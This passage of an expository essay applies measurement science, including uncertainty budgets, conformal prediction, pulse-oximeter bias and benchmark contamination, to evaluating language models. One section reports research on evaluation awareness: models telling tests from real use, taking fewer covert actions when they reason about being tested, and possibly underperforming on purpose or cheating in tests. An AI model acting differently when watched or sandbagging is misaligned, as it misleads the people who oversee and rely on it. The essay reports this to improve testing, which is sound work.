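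Comparisons between models are misleading when the scores come from different harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, reports that many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and admits that TNW did so too. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but it is 37 points smaller than the reported one.

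### When the instrument changes

Updates released under an unchanged product name matter because they can improve average performance while making something else worse. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.2, at 79.5% against 67.7%, and less sensitive to rewording. But it was less robust to changes in the format of tools and data, scoring 0.919 against 1.000. That difference amounts to only about two tasks, so it may be due to chance. GPT-4's confidence became less well calibrated after post-training, which is stronger evidence that changing a model can worsen a property someone had already measured.

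After repairing or adjusting an instrument, laboratories recalibrate it before anyone relies on it again. Careful laboratories also record its readings before the repair, so that they can decide whether earlier results need correcting. A chatbot's user may be unable to make a similar check after an update, because nobody outside the company can test the old version once the developer withdraws it. If a hospital discovers that the new version gets a certain dose wrong, it can't find out whether the old one did too unless it saved the old version's answers.

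The rule also assumes that somebody knows about the change. Laboratory staff guard against unnoticed changes by measuring the same object regularly and investigating if the result changes. A hospital could similarly ask its chatbot the same set of questions every week. It would first have to ask them several times in one day to learn how much the answers normally vary, so that it could recognize drift.

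The hospital should also compare the chatbot's answers one by one before and after an update. Suppose the chatbot gets 360 of 400 questions right both times, but 20 answers that were right are now wrong and 20 that were wrong are now right (invented figures). The score is 90% each time, although one answer in ten has changed. If the 20 new errors all concern children's doses, the hospital needs to know. The check also stops working if the questions get into the chatbot's training text.

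### The price of keeping everything fixed

Much of this instability is avoidable. Developers often offer pinned versions through their APIs, which are dated versions of a model that they promise not to change. A company can also download an open model and keep the weights for as long as it likes. If it also fixes the prompt, the settings and the harness, and runs software like that written by Thinking Machines Lab, identical inputs will produce identical outputs, making the model more repeatable than any thermometer.

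A pinned version that the developer hosts still has numerical variation, because the user doesn't choose the processors or batch size. The developer will also eventually retire the version. Keeping an open model avoids both problems, but the company must run its own computers, accept slower replies if it wants them to be exactly repeatable, and perhaps settle for a weaker model. Any pinned model also keeps its faults, and its knowledge goes out of date.

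Using the same prompt every time makes the effect of its wording constant without removing it, so repeating the question no longer reveals that effect. A constant error can be acceptable if people can correct for it, as they can with a clock that is always ten minutes fast. But if a wording helps with some questions and hurts with others, no single adjustment will correct all the answers, and a test with that prompt can establish only how often they are wrong.

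That figure is useful to a company that sorts letters, because it can use the same prompt every time and change only the letter. Someone who asks a chatbot about whatever comes up writes a new prompt each time, so they have no fixed wording to test.

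## Where a tested error rate still holds

A thermometer's maker tests it under some conditions and states where the results apply. A nurse who keeps within those limits can rely on the error the maker measured, even though nobody tested the thermometer on every patient or in every room where it is used. Someone who trusts a chatbot because of its test scores also assumes that the results apply to her own use, but she usually has no statement of where they apply.

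### Rated operating conditions

OIML defines a rated operating condition as one that must hold during a measurement for the instrument to perform as designed. Makers generally give a range for the measured quantity and for each influence quantity. A clinical thermometer might be rated for patients between 32 and 42 °C in rooms between 10 and 40 °C (invented figures). People often test an instrument under narrower reference conditions, such as a room at 23 °C, to compare results. Makers may also state limiting conditions, such as a night in a freezing ambulance, which the thermometer must survive undamaged but where it need not read correctly.

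The thermometer's maker can write this list because only a few things affect the reading, physics suggests which ones, and a nurse can check them before she starts. The effects also vary smoothly, so if the error is small in rooms at 10, 25 and 40 °C, the maker has good reason to expect a small error at 30 °C without testing it.

A similar list for a chatbot would have to include the question's language, subject, length and wording, how recent the facts are, any documents the user attaches, and the chatbot's settings and version. Ten such influence quantities with only four values each would give over a million combinations. Thermometers have many combinations too, but their makers understand the mechanism well enough to ignore most of them.

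Some conditions would be hard for the user to check. She knows what language she is writing in, but not how often the answer appeared in the training text, which probably matters more. The developer also can't interpolate between tests, because questions about tax rules and questions about rashes don't lie on a single scale.

A company that uses a model only to sort letters is in a better position. It could rate the model for typed English letters under two pages long, and have an ordinary program pass everything else to a person.

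### An instrument that works better for some people

A list of conditions can also leave out something important, as happened with pulse oximeters. A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip, shines red and infrared light through it, and uses the amount that gets through to estimate what share of the blood's hemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Skin pigment also affects the light. Hospital staff can check the reading by measuring oxygen saturation directly in blood taken from an artery.

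Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements in American hospitals. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) summarized their results for patients whose oximeters showed oxygen saturation of 92 to 96%. At the University of Michigan, arterial saturation was below 88% in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients. In a second group, from several hospitals, the rates were 17% and 6%.

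In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026), Martin, Doidge and colleagues measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer instead of relying on recorded race. They tested five oximeter models that England's health service had supplied to Covid patients at home, and collected 11,018 pairs of readings and blood results from 903 intensive care patients. At the same true oxygen saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin.

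That matters because patients at home were supposed to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeter showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the model. False alarms were less common with dark skin.

A small constant error can have this effect when many patients are close to the threshold. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92% and the readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points (invented figures). About 16% of them will be above 94%. If the oximeter also reads 1.5 points too high, about 40% will be. The usual measure of overall accuracy is the root mean square error,

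√(bias² + scatter²),

which rises only from 2.0 to 2.5.

Even this rise was missing in the real data, where Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the root mean square error across skin tones. All five models read too low at high saturations, where most of the measurements were, so a higher reading for dark skin was often closer to the truth. Yet root mean square error is the only performance measure in the current international standard, which requires tests on just 10 people and has no rule about skin tone. Draft guidance from the American regulator in January 2025 recommends testing at least 150 people with varied skin tones, but would still allow a difference of 1.5 points.

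Other evidence suggests the error depends on more than skin tone. Barker and Wilson (2022), in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, report average errors of only −0.20 points for Black volunteers and −0.05 for white ones. Both are officers of the company that makes the oximeter. Their result needn't conflict with the hospital studies, because the company had calibrated the device on nearly equal numbers of dark-skinned and light-skinned people, and all 75 volunteers were healthy. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* notes that tests on healthy volunteers provide no information about patients with poor blood flow to the hands. Martin and colleagues cite evidence that poor blood flow worsens the error related to skin tone, so their own figures may be too high for people at home, who are less ill than patients in intensive care.

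A doctor can't correct for all this by subtracting a point for dark skin, because the right correction varies with the oximeter model and the patient's true saturation. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans' hospitals, found that readings for Black patients were less precise as well as more biased. Even after a blood test had confirmed an oximeter reading, a later normal reading was less reassuring for a Black patient than for a white one.

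### One score, several error rates

A benchmark score is also an average, so it depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a medical chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions in English and 70% of those in Yoruba (invented figures). On a test that is nine-tenths English, it scores 92.5%. In a Lagos clinic where four in five questions are in Yoruba, the same chatbot would be right only 75% of the time.

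The clinic can do this calculation only if somebody has published separate results for the two languages. Even then, the 70% may hide a further difference, for example between questions about malaria and questions about drug doses. A developer has some reason to expect worse results in languages and subjects with little training text, just as an oximeter's maker has reason to consider whether skin pigment affects readings. But test questions can be grouped in many other ways, and each group needs enough questions to give a useful figure. With 20 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points.

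A question's difficulty is a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong. A pupil who solves a hard equation can probably solve an easier one of the same kind. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites studies in which changing only the names in arithmetic problems drastically shifted models' performance. New names don't make a problem harder for a person, so a model that fails after such a change has failed a problem no harder than the one it solved. The best recent models seem less sensitive to wording, but a tester should still include easy questions rather than assume the model will get them right.

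A high general score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Kearns analyzed results from a public leaderboard and found that a model's size predicted its scores very strongly. Researchers who used standard statistical methods to extract separate abilities from such scores often recovered little more than size. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, but a clinic needs to know which questions its chatbot gets wrong.

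### Test questions that behave like real ones

Clinical chemists have a related problem with reference materials. A hospital can check its glucose analyzer with a bottle of processed serum whose glucose content is certified, but processing may alter the serum in ways that affect the reading. Suppose the analyzer reads patients' blood 2% too high and the processed serum 8% too low (invented figures). Staff who trust the bottle will scale up every result by 1/0.92, which will make patients' results about 11% too high. The check will have made the analyzer much less accurate, even though the certificate was correct.

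The material in this example lacks commutability. Chemists test for this property by measuring the reference material and ordinary samples with two procedures, such as a trusted reference method and the hospital's analyzer. The material is commutable if the two procedures' results relate to each other in nearly the same way for the reference material as for the ordinary samples.

Researchers could check a benchmark in a similar way. Experts would carefully answer a set of benchmark questions and a set of real users' questions, and the researchers would compare the model's answers with theirs. If the model's answers matched the experts' on 90% of the benchmark questions but only 70% of the users' questions, the benchmark would not be commutable for that model, even if every answer in its key were correct.

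One possible cause of an inflated benchmark score is contamination, which Kearns describes as a model's exposure to benchmark data during training. The model can then reproduce a memorized answer, which it can't do for a new question. Suppose a model would get 70% of a benchmark's questions right without memorization, but has memorized the answers to a quarter of them. Its score will be 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 70% = 77.5%. Researchers can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score falls, though they must make sure the new questions aren't harder.

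OIML advises users to monitor the stability of commutable reference materials regularly. Benchmarks need this even more, because questions that were new to every model when published may be in the training text a year later. OIML also notes that people can use a reference material for calibration or quality assurance in a given measurement, but not both. Similarly, developers who have tuned a model to a benchmark need different questions to test whether it has improved.

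Exam questions can also differ from users' questions even if the model has seen neither before. A medical exam question contains the relevant facts, leaves out most of the irrelevant ones and may offer five answers, only one of them correct. A patient may forget to mention a drug she takes, describe a symptom wrongly or ask about the wrong problem. A model can do well on the exam without being tested on whether it notices missing information.

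Kearns hopes to get better estimates of what models can do by combining many benchmarks, since faults in individual tests should partly cancel out. This works for faults that raise some scores and lower others, such as random mistakes in labeling. It can't remove a fault that most benchmarks share. If contamination raises nearly all the scores, or nearly all the questions are tidier than real ones, the average will be too high.

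### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to give a guarantee about new cases. The guarantee requires little of the model, but it holds only if the cases meet a precisely defined condition.

Suppose a company's model assigns each incoming letter a probability for each of several departments. The company wants a short list of departments that includes the right one at least 90% of the time. (All the numbers here are invented.)

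Staff first collect 99 letters that the model hasn't seen in training and decide which department should get each one. They then score each letter as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right department. If the model gave the right department 0.8, the score is 0.2, so a high score means the model did badly.

They then put the scores in order and find the 90th smallest. In general, for *n* letters and a permitted error rate α, they take the score at position

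(*n* + 1)(1 − α),

rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Say the 90th score is 0.85.

When a new letter arrives, the company lists every department with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives billing 0.60, complaints 0.25, sales 0.10 and legal 0.05, the list is billing and complaints.

The guarantee holds if the new letter is of the same sort as the other 99, because its unknown true score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right department is on the list. Ties can only raise this chance. The guarantee doesn't require the model to be accurate or its confidence to be well calibrated. A bad model gets the same coverage with longer lists, and if a list includes every department, the company knows that the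 model hasn't helped.

"Of the same sort" means that the 100 letters are exchangeable, so every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. This is true if somebody shuffles a year's letters and draws all 100 from the pile. The guarantee no longer applies if the 99 came from last spring and the new one concerns a price rise in autumn, because the letters are then not exchangeable. Exchangeability works like a rated operating condition, except that it is harder to check. A nurse can read the room temperature before she takes a measurement, but nobody can tell that a letter is exchangeable by looking at it.

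Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over all letters. If nine letters in ten are in English, the lists could be right for 93% of those and only 63% of the rest, since 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%. Staff can repeat the procedure separately for each language if they think to do so and have enough letters in each. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of 99 letters. With any one set, the share of lists that are right typically differs from 90% by about 3 points.

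Like nominal examination, this simple form of the method needs a fixed list of possible answers. A general chatbot poses a further problem because nobody knows what population the next question comes from.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. The laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly, and repeating the test would have given the same result, but the cars' emissions on the road could not be inferred from it.

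Language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use too, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 746 conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether its purpose was to get a practical task done or to measure performance, and scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC for telling test records from real ones ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where 0.5 is chance. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

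If developers drew test cases and real cases from the same source, the two would be exchangeable, and no model could tell them apart better than chance. The models in this study did better than chance, so the benchmarks differ recognizably from the real conversations, whether or not the models ever act on the difference.

Measurements of evaluation awareness also have influence quantities. Li and colleagues had six models judge records of real use that each of the six had produced. Every judge rated the records from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and the model that produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Some of what looks like evaluation awareness may therefore be recognition of a writing style. The choice of question also affects the result. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never gave answers that indicated a test when asked about the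 motive behind the task, but did so over 89% of the time when asked about the task's origin.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Other researchers count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of some runs. They also cite a report from Anthropic, the model's developer, that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

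Such counts need a baseline, because a model may also suspect a test when there isn't one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam's rate was similar in safety tests and real traffic, except in tests of whether users could talk the model out of its safeguards. The report cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this caution. In all six open models it studied, a probe of the model's internal numbers separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

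Recognizing a test matters most if it changes what the model does. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments on covert actions, in which a model secretly does something it shouldn't. Models took fewer such actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and removing that reasoning could make the actions more frequent. A model can therefore look safer in a test than it is in use. Volkswagen's engineers intended their software to cheat. A model could learn to tell tests from real use without anybody intending it, and the test result would still mislead people.

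The evidence that models respond differently when they suspect a test is stronger for conduct than for factual accuracy. A model asked for a country's capital has no obvious reason to change its answer because it suspects a test. However, Li and colleagues mention that models may deliberately underperform in tests of ability, or use their knowledge of the test to cheat.

Making tests look more realistic is a partial remedy. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that some suspicion of being tested may be unavoidable, because many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform for real users. But if the test tasks have the same distribution as the tasks in real use, the tasks themselves should make the model equally suspicious in both settings, and the results still represent what will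 happen in use.

The surest way to get that match is to test on actual use. Researchers discovered Volkswagen's discrepancy by measuring exhaust from cars on the road. A hospital could draw 200 of last month's chatbot replies at random and have pharmacists check them. If 10 are wrong, the error rate for that month was about 5%, give or take 3 points. The model can't treat the sampled replies differently, because the hospital picks them after the model has written them. If only eight of the 200 concern children's doses, the hospital knows very little about the error rate for those replies and should sample them at a higher rate. Martin and colleagues similarly recruited extra patients with dark skin.

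## Uncertainty budgets

Metrologists use an uncertainty budget to list the sources of uncertainty in a result, give the size of each and combine them. The hospital that checked 200 chatbot replies estimated an error rate of 5%, plus or minus 3 percentage points, but that margin covered only sampling error. Its pharmacists may also have marked some replies wrongly, and the developer may have changed the model since.

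### The Guide's method

The usual rules for uncertainty budgets come from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. Its main text is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), from the JCGM, a joint committee of international metrology and standards organizations. The guide grew out of a survey that 21 laboratories had answered by early 1979. Almost all of them wanted a common procedure, but they didn't agree on what it should be.

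The first step is to write an equation for the result. For the nurse's thermometer it could be

temperature = reading + calibration correction + rounding correction + drift correction.

The calibration correction is −0.3 °C, because the laboratory found that the thermometer read 0.3 degrees too high. The best estimate for each of the other two corrections is zero, but they stay in the equation because their true values may not be exactly zero.

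Next, the analyst gives each input a standard uncertainty, which is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. A Type A evaluation calculates it from the variation in repeated observations, such as 20 readings taken in a steady bath. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a certificate, a handbook or the maker's specification. For example, a display that shows 38.5 °C may have rounded any temperature between 38.45 and 38.55 °C. If all of these are equally likely, the standard deviation is half the width of the range divided by √3, or 0.05/√3 ≈ 0.029 °C.

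Type B evaluations involve judgment, but the JCGM considers they can be as reliable as Type A evaluations. A standard deviation calculated from only ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%.

The last step combines the inputs. If their errors are unrelated, the combined standard uncertainty *u* of the result is given by

*u*² = Σ *c*ᵢ² *u*ᵢ²,

where *u*ᵢ is the standard uncertainty of one input and *c*ᵢ is its sensitivity coefficient, meaning how much the result changes when that input changes by one unit. The resistance of the platinum wire in the earlier example rises by 0.4 ohms per degree, so an extra ohm in the cable changes the result by 2.5 degrees. If the cable's resistance is uncertain by 0.02 ohms, it contributes 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05 °C.

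The formula adds squares because unrelated errors partly cancel. When errors are related, each pair of inputs adds a further term,

2 *c*ᵢ *c*ⱼ *r* *u*ᵢ *u*ⱼ,

where *r* is the correlation between the two errors. JCGM gives the example of ten resistors connected in a row, all calibrated against the same standard, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohms. If the standard is wrong, all ten are wrong in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm. Someone who ignored the correlation would get 0.32.

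### A thermometer's budget

Here is a budget for the nurse's thermometer, with invented numbers. Every sensitivity coefficient is 1.

| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty (°C) | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Type B, from the certificate | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Resolution | Type B, from the display's steps | 0.029 | 0.0008 |
| Repeatability | Type A, from repeated readings | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
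| Drift | Type B, from earlier calibrations | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Combined | | 0.076 | 0.0058 |

Metrologists often multiply the combined uncertainty by a coverage factor, usually between 2 and 3, to get a range that probably contains the true value. A factor of 2 gives an uncertainty of 0.15 °C, and if the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the range covers about 95% of cases. The nurse who reads 38.5 °C can conclude that the patient is at 38.2 °C, give or take 0.15 °C.

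She can also use the budget to see what would improve the result. If she averages four readings, repeatability falls from 0.04 to 0.02, but the combined uncertainty falls only from 0.076 to 0.068, because all four readings share the same calibration error. NIST's *Type A evaluations for calibration designs* makes the similar point that extra readings on the same day hardly help a laboratory whose results vary more from day to day than from one reading to the next.

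A shared error can also be an advantage. Suppose the nurse only wants to know how much the temperature has risen in the past hour. Calibration and drift errors affect both readings equally, so they cancel in the difference. Resolution and repeatability errors count once for each reading, which gives an uncertainty of √(2 × (0.029² + 0.04²)) = 0.07 °C. Treating the two readings as unrelated would give 0.11 °C.

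### A budget for a model's accuracy

Suppose a language model gets 80% of 400 test questions right (all the numbers in this example are invented). The standard error from the choice of questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02. The testers then try several wordings of the prompt, find that accuracy varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.03, and add that as a Type A item. From the effects of past updates they judge that a change of version could contribute another 0.02, which is a Type B item. The combined standard uncertainty is

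√(0.02² + 0.03² + 0.02²) = 0.041,

so with a coverage factor of 2 the accuracy is 80%, give or take 8 points. Someone who considered only the choice of questions would have said 4 points. Using 4,000 questions would cut that to 1.3 points, but the full figure would still be about 7, because more questions do nothing about the prompt or the version.

Which items belong in the budget depends on how the model is used. A company that always uses the prompt and model version it tested can leave both out. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, warns that systematic drift between versions can look like noise. A company that knows its model has changed should therefore test it again instead of just widening the margin.

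This budget is sound, but it covers the uncertainty in the model's overall accuracy. The thermometer's 0.15 °C applies to every reading the nurse takes, while the model's 8 points apply to the estimate that 80% of its answers are right. The testers could nearly eliminate that uncertainty by using a million questions and fixing the prompt and version, but the next answer would still have a one in five chance of being wrong.

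### Questions and answers as sources of variation

Error bars were rare in language model testing when *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the basic statistics. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The score then varies because another draw might have been easier or harder, and because the model might have answered the same questions differently on another try.

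Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the variation among answers to the same question. In Miller's example, the model's chance of being right differs from question to question and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Differences between questions then contribute 1/12 to the variance of a single answer's score, and randomness in the answers contributes 1/6. Asking every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

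Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation between answers without repeated runs, but on a true-or-false test it doesn't reduce the total variance. The model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance due to the questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the original total, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

A model's errors on different questions can also be related, like the errors in the resistors. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error on one such test three times as large.

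When testers compare two models on the same questions, the correlation helps them, just as using one thermometer twice helped the nurse. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the effect for a test of 164 programming problems. If testers compare only the overall scores, the models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If they compare question by question and average the scores of repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. Across many tests, Wang found that variation between a model's repeated answers usually added more uncertainty to such comparisons than the choice of questions did.

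Testers first have to decide which kind of accuracy they are measuring. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all similar questions. The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to estimates of generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when there is no good evidence that they would differ on other similar questions.

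Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with mixed models, statistical models that treat each question's difficulty as a random draw. They applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method needs more assumptions than simple averaging, but it gave narrower margins of error and separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, compares two sets of reasoning problems, on both of which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but their accuracy varied more between questions. On problems about whether an argument is logically valid, they were less consistent on each question. A user who asks the same question twice is therefore more likely to notice an unreliable answer about an argument than one about a table.

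### Graders and prompts

Many tests have no answer key that a program can apply, so researchers use other language models as graders. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much this adds to the uncertainty. Three models judged whether 141 replies from four chatbots were safe. About 73% of the variance in the average rating came from the graders. Differences in their overall strictness accounted for 43.8%, and the rest came from disagreements over particular replies and from different reactions to the wording of the grading prompt. The wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%. (MLCommons, which publishes this safety test, paid Messing's salary for the work.)

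Asking the same grader again doesn't solve this problem. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models grade the same outputs and repeated the grading ten times. Scores varied two to four times as much between graders as between one grader's repeated attempts. On one measure, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini 0.823. A laboratory with two balances that disagreed this consistently would calibrate both against a standard. For graders, the nearest equivalent is a set of outputs that people have carefully marked.

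A score sometimes depends more on the choice of model than on the thing being measured. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that models from several providers gave the same texts for qualities such as sentiment and integrity. Differences between the texts accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores but only 4% in scores for how specific the texts were, so a specificity score reveals much more about the model than about the text.

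The share of variance due to prompts varies widely. When Messing analyzed MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which OpenAI had measured GPT-4's confidence, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance and prompts only 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Messing had excluded a fifth wording that didn't ask for a letter, so many replies were cut off before the answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. In *Brittlebench* (2026), changes to the input that kept its meaning explained nearly half of the variation in performance, according to Messing, though that is an upper limit because the researchers ran each version only once. Testers therefore can't copy the 0.03 for prompts from someone else's budget. Messing recommends a small pilot study with the prompts, models and graders they intend to use.

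Leaving out such items does more harm as a test gets larger. Messing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, to simulate tests with one grader and one prompt. The tests were meant to estimate the average over three graders and five prompts. The usual 95% margin worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained that average only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the margin around a value specific to one grader and one prompt.

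The same mistake can make a ranking look more certain than it is. The error margins on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. These margins don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and for differences between harnesses, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

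Even a complete study of this kind finds only errors that vary. If no question in a test of offensive language includes coded insults, the score can be too good with every grader and prompt. Messing acknowledges this limit, which also applies to thermometers. JCGM notes that people can include a systematic effect in a budget only if they have recognized it.

### Errors that don't scatter

A thermometer's uncertainty budget relies on most errors being small. After correction, readings scatter around the true temperature. An error of 0.1 degrees is common, one of half a degree is very rare, and a nurse doesn't expect one of ten degrees. The standard deviation is useful because it describes this pattern.

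Confabulations don't fit into an uncertainty budget. The three dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday aren't rough estimates of the right one. Their average is 27 April, which is no better than any of the three. When a model invents the name of a court case, nobody can even calculate its distance from the right name.

A standard deviation is misleading when most answers are exact and a few are far off. Suppose a model dates historical events, getting 95 in 100 exactly right and missing the other five by 50 years in either direction. The standard deviation of its errors is √(0.05 × 50²) ≈ 11 years, so with a coverage factor of 2 its stated uncertainty is ±22 years. That range contains the true year 95% of the time, but it is far too wide for the 95 exact answers and less than half as wide as needed for the other five.

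Metrologists leave gross errors, such as a nurse writing 83.5 instead of 38.5, out of the uncertainty budget. These errors are lapses from the procedure, and JCGM explains that measures of uncertainty are not meant to cover blunders in recording or analyzing data. It adds that a review of the data can usually find large blunders, as it would here, because no living patient has a temperature of 83.5 °C. Neither reason for leaving out gross errors holds for a chatbot. The model produces a confabulated birthday in the same way as its correct answers, and the false date is as plausible as a real one. Such errors may be most of what a chatbot's user has to worry about.

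### Probabilities instead of margins

One reply is that probabilities can express uncertainty about a discrete answer, so uncertainty doesn't have to be a distance. For example, 80% for Canberra, with the rest divided between Sydney and Melbourne, is a good statement of uncertainty provided the model's confidence is well calibrated for questions of that kind.

An uncertainty budget can also be made up of probabilities, but they combine differently. In an invented example, a chatbot answers questions about opening hours by searching the web. It finds the wrong page 3% of the time, the right page is out of date 1% of the time, and the model miscopies the hours 2% of the time. If these faults are independent and any of them makes the answer wrong, the answer is right 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 94% of the time. The chance of an error is about 6%, close to the plain sum. Adding squares, as for the thermometer,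 would give 3.7%, which is too low because one fault doesn't cancel another. Small items therefore matter more in this kind of budget. Correlation also works differently, since the total could be as low as 3% if all the faults occurred on the same few questions.

Dividing probability among possible answers only works if the list includes the right one. Someone who asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and gave each date a third of the probability would have left none for the true date. She could reserve some probability for "something else", but she would need test results on similar questions to know how much.

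Laboratories that determine blood groups report a category. Metrologists include the chance of reporting the wrong group in examination uncertainty, treating it as an ordinary error that the laboratory can count. A company that sorts letters into categories can also report which mistakes are common, which is useful if treating a complaint as an invoice is worse than the reverse. A general chatbot has no fixed list of categories, so its user can't get a comparable figure for her next question.

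Numerical answers need both a margin of error and a probability that the answer falls within it. In a hypothetical test, pharmacists check 1,000 of a chatbot's replies about doses and find that 980 are right to within 1%, while 20 are wrong by factors of up to ten. A single margin would not show this difference. An accurate certificate would state that a dose has a 98% probability of being within 1% of the correct one, and that otherwise it may be ten times too large.

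## Agreement between independent instruments

A thermometer's maker could prepare a careful uncertainty budget and still miss a fault that makes every reading a degree too high. A second instrument can reveal such a fault by giving different readings. If the two agree, people have more reason to believe both, but how much more depends on whether the same fault could have affected both.

### Dots in blood platelets

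In *Microscopes* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking describes small dots seen under an electron microscope in platelets, the tiny bodies that help blood clot. Biologists, who call the dots dense bodies, guessed that they had an important function. But the dots could have been artifacts, meaning apparent results produced by the instrument or the procedure rather than by the object.

Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, tested this with slices of platelets fixed to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. He compared electron microscope pictures of the slices with fluorescence microscope pictures taken after the slices were stained. He used the letters to match up parts of the pictures, and the dots had the same arrangement in both. Skaer had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts, but after five minutes with the finished pictures he was convinced that he was wrong.

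One of these microscopes sends electrons through the specimen, and the other detects light that the specimen gives off. Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two such different processes kept producing the same pattern of dots when the cell contained no such structure. The pattern matters as much as the difference between the microscopes. Suppose, for illustration, that dots could appear in any of 100 places. A single dot would match by chance one time in 100, but five dots could be arranged in about 75 million ways, so two unrelated artifacts would almost never match.

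Hacking accepts that the argument is not conclusive. It also leaves open what dense bodies are, which is a question for biochemists.

### Thirteen ways to count molecules

In 1913, the French physicist Jean Perrin argued for the existence of atoms and molecules, which nobody could then see, by pointing out that thirteen different ways of measuring Avogadro's number agreed, as Schupbach (2018) recounts in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. Avogadro's number, about 6 × 10²³, is the number of molecules in a mole of a substance (18 grams of water, for example). One method used the jiggling of tiny grains in water, another the blue of the sky, and others radioactivity. If matter were not made of molecules, it would be very hard to explain why calculations from such different phenomena give the same number.

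### What makes two methods independent

Scientists call a result robust if they get it by several methods that differ in the right way. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen trace much of the philosophical discussion of robustness to William Wimsatt, who in 1981 set out what it is and when and why it is valuable. Wimsatt required the methods' chances of failure to be independent. If each of *n* methods misleads people with probability *p*, the probability that they all do is then *pⁿ*. Three methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail only one time in 1,000. Adding an independent method therefore reduces the risk that all of them mislead, unlike adding a calibration to a traceability chain, which increases the uncertainty.

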